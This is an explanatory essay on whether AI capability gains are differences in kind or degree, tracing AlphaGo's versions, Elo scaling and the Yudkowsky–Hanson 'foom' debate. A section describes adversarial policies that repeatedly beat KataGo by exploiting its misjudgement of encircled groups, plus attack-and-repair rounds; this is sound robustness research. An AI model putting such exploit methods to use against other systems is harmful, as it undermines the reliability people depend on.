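# Differences in kind and in degree between AI systems, and how far they can be foreseen: AlphaGo and after

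## What a difference in kind and a difference in degree mean for an AI capability

AlphaGo is a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, five months after a weaker version had beaten the European champion. People still disagree about whether the program had gained a new kind of ability or much more of an old one, and about whether anyone could have predicted how much it would improve in those five months.

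The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defines differences in degree and in kind in *Intellect* (2020), a reprint of older work. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't.

Adler's distinction between "superficial" and "radical" differences in kind matters more here than the definitions. People can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, so the three seem to differ in kind. But their molecules are the same and differ only in the degree of their motion. Adler calls such a difference in kind superficial, because an underlying difference in degree causes it. A radical difference in kind has no such cause, and he admits that he cannot offer a safe example of one from physics or from any living thing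 below man. Suppose that two versions of a program differ only in how long they trained. Any contrast in their play, however startling, will be superficial in Adler's sense. Asking whether the versions differ in kind or in degree is then a poor question, because they differ in kind on the surface and in degree underneath.

### Leaps, thresholds and changes of method

In arguments about AI, people use "a difference in kind" for at least three separate events.

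One is a leap, where a measure jumps well ahead of its own trend. For example, someone who saves £1,000 a year and then inherits £20,000 gains twenty years' worth of savings at once. By Adler's definition this is not a difference in kind, because the account only holds more of what it held before. People still call it one when the step is big enough.

Another is a threshold, where a smooth gain passes a level at which something new becomes possible. A child who grows six centimetres a year can one morning reach the door handle and leave the room, though her rate of growth has not changed.

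The last is a change of method. For example, suppose a typist who has always used two fingers learns to touch-type. For the first few weeks she may be no faster than before, so someone would have to watch her hands to notice the change.

Each of these can happen without the others. The inheritance doesn't let the saver do anything new if it stays in the bank, the child grew at her usual rate, and the typist produces the same number of words. A better method is a common cause of a leap, but evidence for a leap is not evidence for a change of method. People switch from one to another in mid-argument because they often occur together.

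Software shows the same separations. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, described a threshold without a leap in *Singularity Skepticism 4*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In his model, an image-recognition system's error rate falls smoothly while the human error rate stays constant. As long as the machine is worse, people do the task themselves and the machine adds nothing. For example, if people err 4% of the time and the machine's error rate halves each year, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, half of all the value the machine can ever add arrives in the year after it draws level, and another quarter the year after that. Over decades this looks like a step, though the error rate fell at a steady pace throughout. One reader fairly objected that there is no single human error rate, since experts and average people differ. That would spread the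 step into a slope, with different users switching at different times.

In chess, a change of method came without a leap in ability. Giraffe, a program that Matthew Lai built at Imperial College London in 2015, learned to judge positions with a neural network, while the leading programs of the day used rules that people had written. It played at about the level of chess programs from the late 1990s.

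A score therefore cannot establish that a system's method has changed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) applies this point to language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. It argues that anyone who claims a new organisation has emerged in such a model should show it in the model's internal mechanism as well as its performance. The paper notes that a pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic using functions that engineers built into it.

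### More of the same parts

The classic statement that quantity can turn into quality comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Being able to take a thing apart does not mean being able to predict it from its parts, because large collections have properties that small ones do not.

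His main example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time, so the pyramid doesn't keep pointing one way. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody observes it flipping at a measurable rate, although in theory it should. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so a sugar molecule from a living thing twists one way and stays that way. The same laws apply to the whole series and only the rate of flipping changes, yet sugar has a stable property, handedness, that ammonia does not have.

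Knowing the underlying laws did little to help physicists foresee differences in kind. They had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone explained it. Anderson's "More Is Different" closes with an exchange from Paris in the 1920s, in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different and Hemingway answers, "Yes, they have more money." Much of the argument over AlphaGo is the same disagreement about whether a difference is one of kind or only of degree.

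How much of this applies to AI is disputed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites Anderson as grounds for expecting large neural networks to reorganise abruptly, in ways that nobody could predict from single neurons. Krakauer and colleagues read him as making a more modest claim, which does not require sudden change. They take "different" to refer to a new and shorter description that works at the larger scale. For example, an engineer can treat water as a fluid with mass and pressure and ignore the molecules.

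Anderson's essay partly supports each side. He writes of mathematically sharp transitions, but he places them in the limit of infinitely large systems, and his own series of molecules is gradual. He establishes that it is hard to deduce a system's properties from its parts, but predicting them from experience can still be easy. People knew when water would freeze long before they had a theory of molecules, and Anderson remarks that the regularity of crystals could be worked out in the mid-19th century without complicated reasoning. His essay therefore gives us reason to expect new properties in larger systems, but not to expect that they will arrive fast or that someone who follows the trend will miss them.

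### The scale decides the shape

To call something a leap, one first needs a ruler. For chess and Go the usual one is the Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised it for chess. Only the gap between two players matters. If A's rating is d points above B's, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If d = 200, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. Then 1/(1 + 0.316) is about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76% of the points.

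Ken Regan derives the formula from betting odds in the notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a seminar on chess data. If A's odds of beating a typical opponent are 3 to 1 and B's are even, a reasonable estimate of A's odds against B is the ratio of the two, 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns that ratio into a difference, so each player needs only one number, and a given gap means the same odds anywhere on the scale. The 400 in the formula is a convention: American chess officials already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a gap of one class to correspond to a score of roughly 75%.

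Rearranging the formula gives odds of 10^(d/400). A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A steady gain in Elo points therefore produces exponential growth in the odds. A program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, by 10 in eight years and by about 5,600 in thirty.

In the table, one program's rating rises past one opponent's in steps of 200 points. The last column assumes five independent games without draws.

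| Rating gap | Odds per game | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0.1 | 9% | under 1% |
| −200 | 0.32 | 24% | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| +200 | 3.2 | 76% | 91% |
| +400 | 10 | 91% | over 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, the expected score follows an S-curve, and the match result changes almost abruptly from loss to win. All four measure the same progress. The public mostly sees the match result, in the last column, because newspapers report matches.

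The formula is a good approximation. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between strong human players. He found that the largest error comes from the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points and which the formula ignores by design. He also found that the weaker human does slightly better than predicted when the rating gap is wide. In nearly 100,000 games between top chess programs, the weaker side did worse than predicted. A 200-point gap between two programs is therefore not quite equivalent to a 200-point gap between two grandmasters.

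In January 2018, Felten and his readers debated whether a steady rise in Elo rating represents linear or exponential progress. In an earlier Princeton CITP post, he had shown that the Elo rating of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. He took this as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines which design better machines must set off runaway growth. If design is like chess, he reasoned, exponential growth in effort produces only linear progress. Readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in quality.

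Replying in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepts their mathematical point. He defines a rival scale, "ExpElo", by exponentiating the Elo rating. It makes the same predictions as Elo, but uses the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. Rescaling in this way can turn any straight line into an exponential, or the reverse. He still calls Elo the natural scale, because chess officials adopted it to classify people long before anyone was arguing about AI, and spaced their classes evenly along it.

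Felten adds that neither scale can rise forever. A player that makes a mistake on 1% of moves plays about half of its fifty-move games perfectly. It would score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so its rating is no more than about 200 points below that of perfect play. He cites an estimate from Regan's research that perfect chess lies near 3600, when the best programs were rated around 3400 to 3500.

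One reader, Sami Liedes, went further, arguing that we can only order players from worse to better and that any numbers assigned to that ordering are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but pointed out that error rate is an obvious measure for tasks such as image recognition. Another reader, on the Boing Boing forum page *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten*, used rock-climbing grades to make a similar complaint. The grades look evenly spaced, but the number of people who can climb at each grade does not change evenly from one to the next.

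Felten conceded too much to Liedes. Elo predicts that if A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, then A will score about 91% against C. An ordering alone does not support that inference, and games can refute it. But Felten's own case for Elo is weak on the key question of whether 200 more points are a lot of extra ability. That officials found the scale convenient for sorting club players has no bearing on this, and his "diminishing returns" disappear when the same data are put on the ExpElo scale. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also argues that the case for runaway growth rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and anyone making such an argument has to specify what is growing and on which scale. Measuring leaps in years of earlier progress partly avoids the problem, because a gain worth ten years on one scale is also worth ten years on the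 other, provided that the curve fits the past.

### Sudden and unforeseen

A change can be sudden without surprising anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, gives the standard example in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In December 1942 physicists in Chicago were stacking layers of graphite and uranium into the first nuclear reactor. The reaction would grow if k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another, was above 1, and die away if it was below. Enrico Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place, he had the last control rod drawn out in stages, announcing where the recording pen would level off, until he announced that it would keep climbing. The reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing some 16,000 times, at a k of 1.0006, whereas at 0.9994 it would have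 died away.

Although k rose gradually, the behaviour of the pile changed completely, and Fermi knew where the change would come. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who reasoned that 57 layers could hardly differ from 56 would have been in serious trouble. A reader replied that Fermi had an exact model of the mechanism and that Yudkowsky had none for AI. Both points are right. Predicting a threshold requires knowing where it lies, which a smooth record of past progress does not show.

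In the opposite case, which is just as common, a gradual change surprises people who rarely observe it. An aunt who visits every third Christmas is astonished that her niece can now reach the door handle, but the girl's parents have measured her height every month. Similarly, when a laboratory tests its program weekly but publishes only twice a year, outsiders' surprise at its progress is evidence of how often they saw results.

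The same system can also be predictable by one measure and unpredictable by another. Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a language model's average performance over a broad body of text improves smoothly and predictably with its size, training data and training computation, while its performance on a particular task may jump without warning. An investor can therefore get a good answer about whether the next model will be better in general, but a safety tester may not be able to learn in advance whether it will do one specific thing.

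Researchers on language models have often failed to distinguish whether an ability is new from whether it could have been predicted. An influential definition from 2022, which Krakauer and colleagues quote and criticise, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes from this that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. That conclusion does not follow, because extrapolating a score that stays at zero may fail while another measurement on the same small models shows steady progress towards the point where the score will rise.

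## AlphaGo from 2015 to 2017: what changed between versions

DeepMind published the ratings, hardware and designs of four versions of AlphaGo, along with experiments in which it removed parts of the program one at a time. This makes AlphaGo an unusually good case for distinguishing between a leap, a threshold and a change of method.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

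### Why Go resisted earlier programs

A program could in principle play Go perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. There are roughly b^d lines, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives b as 35 and d as 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10^123 lines of play in chess and 10^360 in Go, too many for any computer to follow in either game.

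Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position with a formula that mostly counts pieces. Programmers never found a good formula for Go. Every stone is worth the same, and whether a group of stones survives can depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

They partly got around this with rollouts. The program plays the game out from the current position thousands of times, using fast, nearly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, runs more rollouts on the moves that have done well so far. It brought programs to a strong amateur level, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that progress then stalled below professional strength.

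In DeepMind's own tournament, the best of these programs, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908 on the same scale. Those ratings imply that Crazy Stone would win about one game in 280 against him.

### How the first version chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can ignore most moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

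DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games played on an internet server. After three weeks of training on 50 GPUs (graphics chips that also suit neural networks), it predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network.

DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by self-play, running 1.28 million games in one day between the copy and earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in over 80% of games. Without any lookahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games for each move.

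DeepMind trained the value network on positions labelled with the game's eventual winner. Human games worked badly for this because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The value network's error on new positions fell from 0.37 to 0.23.

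The tree search combines the two networks by repeating three steps many thousands of times:

1. From the current position, the program moves down the tree of possible continuations. At each point it picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability and N is the number of times the program has already tried the move.
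2. On reaching a new position, it takes the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout, and averages them.
3. It updates Q and N for every move on the path.

If the policy network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 5%, A's bonus is at first eight times B's. Once the program has tried A seven times and B not at all, the two bonuses are equal, since 0.40/8 = 0.05/1. As the number of tries grows, their results matter more relative to the network's first guess. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

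The finished program played better with the policy network trained only to imitate people than with the copy improved by self-play, although that copy was the stronger player on its own. A search needs several candidate moves to compare, and Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose among a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

### Four versions in two years

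The first version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind later named AlphaGo Fan, beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. They also played five faster, informal games, of which Fan Hui won two. The combined score of 8–2 is about what one would expect from a lead of 240 Elo points, so the program was clearly stronger than he was, but by less than one might infer from the official score.

AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used nearly the same method as the 2015 version. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists the changes. DeepMind made both networks larger and trained them for longer. It also trained the value network on better games, which the full program, including its search, had played quickly against itself. DeepMind repeated this several times, so each round of training used games from a stronger player. The program ran on TPUs,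 chips that Google designed for neural networks.

AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, had a new network and a new training method. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, used the same network design and training method but no human games. It started from random play, used no rollouts, and had no hand-written features beyond the rules and the shape of the board.

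AlphaGo Zero trains by playing itself, using the tree search to choose each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so DeepMind trains the network to predict what the search chose. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Similarly, someone who works out sums on paper may come to know the answers at sight, and can then use them as steps in longer sums.

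For each position, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term is small when the prediction is close to the result. The second term is small when the network's move probabilities, p, match the share of the search's tries that went to each move, π. The third term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing large, which discourages memorising. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that self-play orders the lessons from easy to hard, because the opponent is always as good as the learner.

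AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. A second training run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and produced the version in the table below.

The three-day run included 4.9 million games, played at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 150 moves a game, one machine playing them one at a time would have needed about nine years.

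| Version | Date | Elo rating | Hardware during play | Expected score against the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs, many machines | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs, many machines | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 87% |

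The last column applies the Elo formula to the gaps. For example, AlphaGo Lee's lead of 595 points over AlphaGo Fan means odds of about 31 to 1. (Both DeepMind papers print the formula with e in place of 10, but their worked examples, such as 75% for 200 points, fit base 10.)

Zero's rating was 327 points higher than Master's, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games. Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match. The ratings come from games at five seconds a move, while the match gave each player two hours per game, so the prediction was close even with much longer thinking times. However, luck alone could easily change the score of a 100-game match by several wins.

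The ratings of the strongest versions are less certain. Silver and colleagues warn that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high. They therefore included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, which tie the two earlier versions to human ratings. They list no human games for Master or Zero. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, but this figure is best treated as rough.

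### What hardware, design and search each contributed

In 2016 DeepMind measured how much AlphaGo gained from hardware alone, keeping the trained networks the same and allowing two seconds a move. With one GPU the program had an Elo rating of 2,181. Its rating rose to 2,738 with two GPUs and 2,890 with eight. Running across many machines with a total of 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, it reached 3,168.

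Going from one GPU to 280 raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, a gain in degree. The second GPU added 557 of those points, while going from 176 GPUs to 280 added 28. AlphaGo Lee was rated 571 points above the largest of these set-ups, so adding more of the same machines would not have produced it. Its TPUs were faster and could run larger networks in the same time, so hardware probably helped, but nobody has published a measurement that separates the effect of the chips from that of the better training.

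After March 2016, AlphaGo played on less hardware. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the chips' rated power falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and to a small fraction of that for Master and Zero. Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above Lee and used a twelfth as many TPUs. These figures cover only the machines that played the games, and training Zero took far more hardware.

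DeepMind measured the effect of design by removing parts of the 2015 program and playing the resulting versions against each other on a single machine.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

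Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, was stronger than any version with only one of the three parts and weaker than any version with two. Adding the policy network to the rollouts-only version raised its rating by 959 points, and adding the value network instead raised it by 620. Adding both raised it by 1,433, slightly less than the sum of the two gains. Someone who knew what each part added separately could have predicted the strength of the whole program fairly well.

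DeepMind made a similar comparison for the later design, training four networks on the same two million games played by Zero and giving each one Zero's search. Using a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points compared with AlphaGo Lee's type of network. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Silver and colleagues attribute the second gain partly to faster computation, but more to the single network having to learn features useful for both tasks.

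The first of these gains is not purely due to design, because the residual network was also larger, with 39 layers in its main part where the older type had 12. Shortcuts make very deep networks easier to train, and much of their benefit may have come from the extra depth. The effects of design and size are hard to separate when a new design makes a larger network usable.

The two gains from network design together come to about 1,200 points, roughly the gap between Lee and Master. Silver and Hassabis nonetheless attributed Zero's much greater power to the change of algorithm. This can be consistent with the measured gains, because all four networks in the comparison learned from Zero's games, which the new algorithm had generated. The experiment therefore measured how much the network design adds once such games exist, not how AlphaGo Lee would have done with its old networks and the new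 algorithm.

Search contributed more than either change to the network. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 when it played its first choice in every position without looking ahead, and 5,185 with search, a gain of about 2,100 points. Without search, it was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the 176-GPU system that beat Fan Hui, and should win about 37% of games against it. The 2015 policy network alone had rated 1,517, so the network's rating without search rose by about 1,500 points in two years.

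How much a larger policy network helped also depended on the measure. DeepMind compared small, medium and large networks, which predicted human moves correctly 54.6%, 55.4% and 55.9% of the time. The large network was only 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the small one, but when each played the medium network without search, the large one won 67% of games and the small one 36%. Inside the full program, the large network won 55% and the small one 53%. The gap was smaller there because the large network was slower, which left less time for search.

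### Move 37 and the order of Zero's lessons

The best-known evidence that AlphaGo played in a new way is its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones, where professionals of the time would not have considered playing. Commentators first wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. David Silver, who led the project, later said that the policy network had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it.

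The search rule explains how AlphaGo could still choose Move 37. A move with a tiny probability gets a tiny bonus, but if its few early tries go well, its estimated value, Q, rises and the search returns to it. The network trained to imitate human players ranked Move 37 near the bottom, and the search moved it to the top. The move was new to Go, but AlphaGo found it with the same abilities it used for its ordinary moves.

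During training, AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network matched professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for Zero's, yet Zero was much the stronger player within a day of training. Silver and colleagues conclude that Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

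Their numbers support this only modestly. Even with a gap of five percentage points, Zero agreed with professionals about half the time, in a game with about 250 legal moves per turn. The larger and stronger version of Zero agreed with them more often, 51.3% of the time. That figure should have fallen if Zero had been moving away from human play as it improved. The corner sequences are better evidence because they are specific moves that people had not played before and could inspect afterwards.

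AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout training, partly because DeepMind let a new network generate the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game trial against the current one. This rule kept a bad update from spoiling the games that later networks learned from.

Zero learned parts of the game in a different order from humans, which the smooth curve does not show. After three hours it grabbed stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it understood the basics of which groups live and which die. But it grasped ladders only much later. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it by one stone, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, because the pattern is simple and they can follow the diagonal with a finger. The 2015 AlphaGo did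 not have to learn them, because DeepMind had given it a hand-written feature that worked out ladders in advance.

Anyone following AlphaGo Zero's rating during training could have made a good guess at its rating a few hours later, but the curve didn't show whether it understood ladders yet. Experience with human pupils would have been misleading, because people learn ladders early and Zero learned them late.

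### Game 4 and the weakness in KataGo

AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol after responding badly to his 78th move, which wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reported that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79 but that its estimated chance of winning did not drop until about move 87. DeepMind found that the policy network had given Lee's move a probability of about one in ten thousand, as it had for AlphaGo's own move 37. The search explores low-probability moves less, so it had probably not looked far enough into the replies. The search rule that let AlphaGo find move 37 could therefore also leave it unprepared for an equally unlikely move by its opponent.

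One lost game might be bad luck, but later experiments on KataGo revealed a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly. KataGo is a strong public program that David Wu trained with methods like Zero's. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot run the same tests on it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search tries, or "visits", per move. KataGo is already superhuman above about 64 visits.

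The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Human experts can learn this strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Elo gives each player a single rating, so it cannot describe these results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, which is already far above every human's.

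In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of games without any search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this and two other kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
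|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the new adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. But that version also had a second weakness, unrelated to rings. An adversary that induced it to give away two stones for nothing won 91% of games at 512 visits.

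The most thorough attempt took nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation still won 81% of games at 512 visits, although *Iterated adversarial training* reports that its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits.

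Wu had proposed that KataGo fails on large rings because its type of network judges a group one neighbourhood at a time. The last row of the table shows a professional-level program that Tseng and colleagues built with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It failed on rings too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

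To a person, all these rings are the same easy problem. KataGo learned to handle the particular rings in its training and then failed on slightly different ones. So it does not judge a group's safety by the general rule that people use, even though it judges well enough to beat any of them in normal games. No competent amateur would keep losing to the ring, whereas a very good human might eventually have found move 37. The failure is therefore stronger evidence than any brilliant move that the program's method differs from a human's.

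### Leap, threshold or change of method

AlphaGo Fan rated 1,215 points above Crazy Stone, but whether that was a leap depends on how fast Go programs had been improving before 2015. Within AlphaGo's own series, the March 2016 version, AlphaGo Lee, was not a leap. Ratings rose by 119 points a month from Fan to Lee, 112 from Lee to Master, and 36 from Master to Zero. These rates are approximate because they divide each gain by the months between the dates in the table, which are those of matches and announcements.

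When the first paper appeared in January 2016, outsiders had a rating for only one version of AlphaGo, which was already three months old, so they could not infer a trend.

There clearly was a threshold. A professional rated halfway between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee would have had a 97% chance of winning a five-game match against the program in October 2015, and a 3% chance five months later. A steady gain of 595 rating points is enough to produce this reversal.

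Between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind mostly enlarged the networks, trained them for longer on better games and ran them on faster chips. The method changed more at other steps. Fan, unlike Crazy Stone, had learned to judge positions, and Master had a different training loop and network from Lee. The version that beat Lee Sedol therefore changed least in method from its predecessor, although it is the one people argue about most when they discuss differences in kind. The most radical change in the series was training Zero without human games, which came with the smallest gain in rating.

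## The dispute over what AlphaGo showed

When AlphaGo appeared, people were already arguing about how AI would come to outperform humans. Yudkowsky had debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Both expected fast change once AI could replace most human workers. Yudkowsky thought that one team's program might start improving its own design and pull far ahead of the rest of the world within a few hours or a few years, an event known as "foom". Hanson expected many firms to improve many programs and buy parts from one another, so that no team would ever get very far ahead.

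Hanson later traced the disagreement to lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. A team that makes one of the large steps can jump past its rivals. DeepMind had clearly jumped past its rivals at Go, but the two men disagreed about what that implied for AI in general.

### One company with a big insight

In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that this victory, unlike Deep Blue's at chess, was a sign that powerful AI might be near. People learn Go largely by intuition. He reasoned that if a neural network could do something similar, current methods might already share something basic with the way the brain learns.

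Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, returned to the debate with Hanson in March, during the Seoul match. He argued that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else, citing how little it had taken from its competitors. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs and had used few of the refinements in the best free ones. It kept Monte Carlo tree search, which everyone in the field knew about, but mostly worked out the details from scratch. In 2008 he had pointed out to Hanson that AI companies did not trade parts. Hanson had replied that AI was still terrible and that trade would come as it improved. AI had improved by 2016, but Yudkowsky saw no more trade than before.

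Yudkowsky also argued that powerful methods advance in jumps, because a big insight has more effect when there is more hardware to run it on. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to get from landing one person on Mars to overpopulating it. The joke fits AlphaGo's match results, since it beat Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol five months later, but not its ratings, which rose at about the same monthly rate over the following ten months.

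Yudkowsky also claimed that the range of human-level skill is small and programs cross it quickly, so that at any given time an AI is either much worse than a given person or much better. DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if the program had been exactly as strong as Lee on that date. Early in the match, Yudkowsky had said that a 3–2 result would surprise him most, and AlphaGo won 4–1. He estimated that programs and the best humans were roughly equal for one week in late January.

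We can check that week against the ratings. Between October and March, AlphaGo gained about 27 Elo points a week, which raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 54%. Going from 24% to 76% against a fixed opponent took 400 points and over three months. That is still quick, but it covers only the range around one top professional. Programs had already spent decades at the level of human amateurs, so the region is small only if it excludes most Go players.

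Yudkowsky wrote the March piece after the second game, and after the fourth he added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated it. He had argued that anyone who thought they saw AlphaGo make a mistake should conclude that they had misjudged the position, much as someone who thinks they see a pattern in share prices is probably wrong. AlphaGo then made some moves that were simply bad. In the note he suggested that the "Kasparov window", the period when a program is partly superhuman but a person can still find its flaws and sometimes beat it, might be wider than he had thought. The later attacks on KataGo support the note over the article, since human experts could still learn in 2022 to beat a program rated far above them. The fourth game did not undermine his points about DeepMind's lead over other companies, because they did not depend on AlphaGo playing without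 mistakes.

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he took Hanson to be saying that rapid gains were unlikely because a program needs so much accumulated knowledge of each field. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all of it. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them. They had done so without redesigning themselves, although self-improvement had been most of Yudkowsky's original argument for foom.

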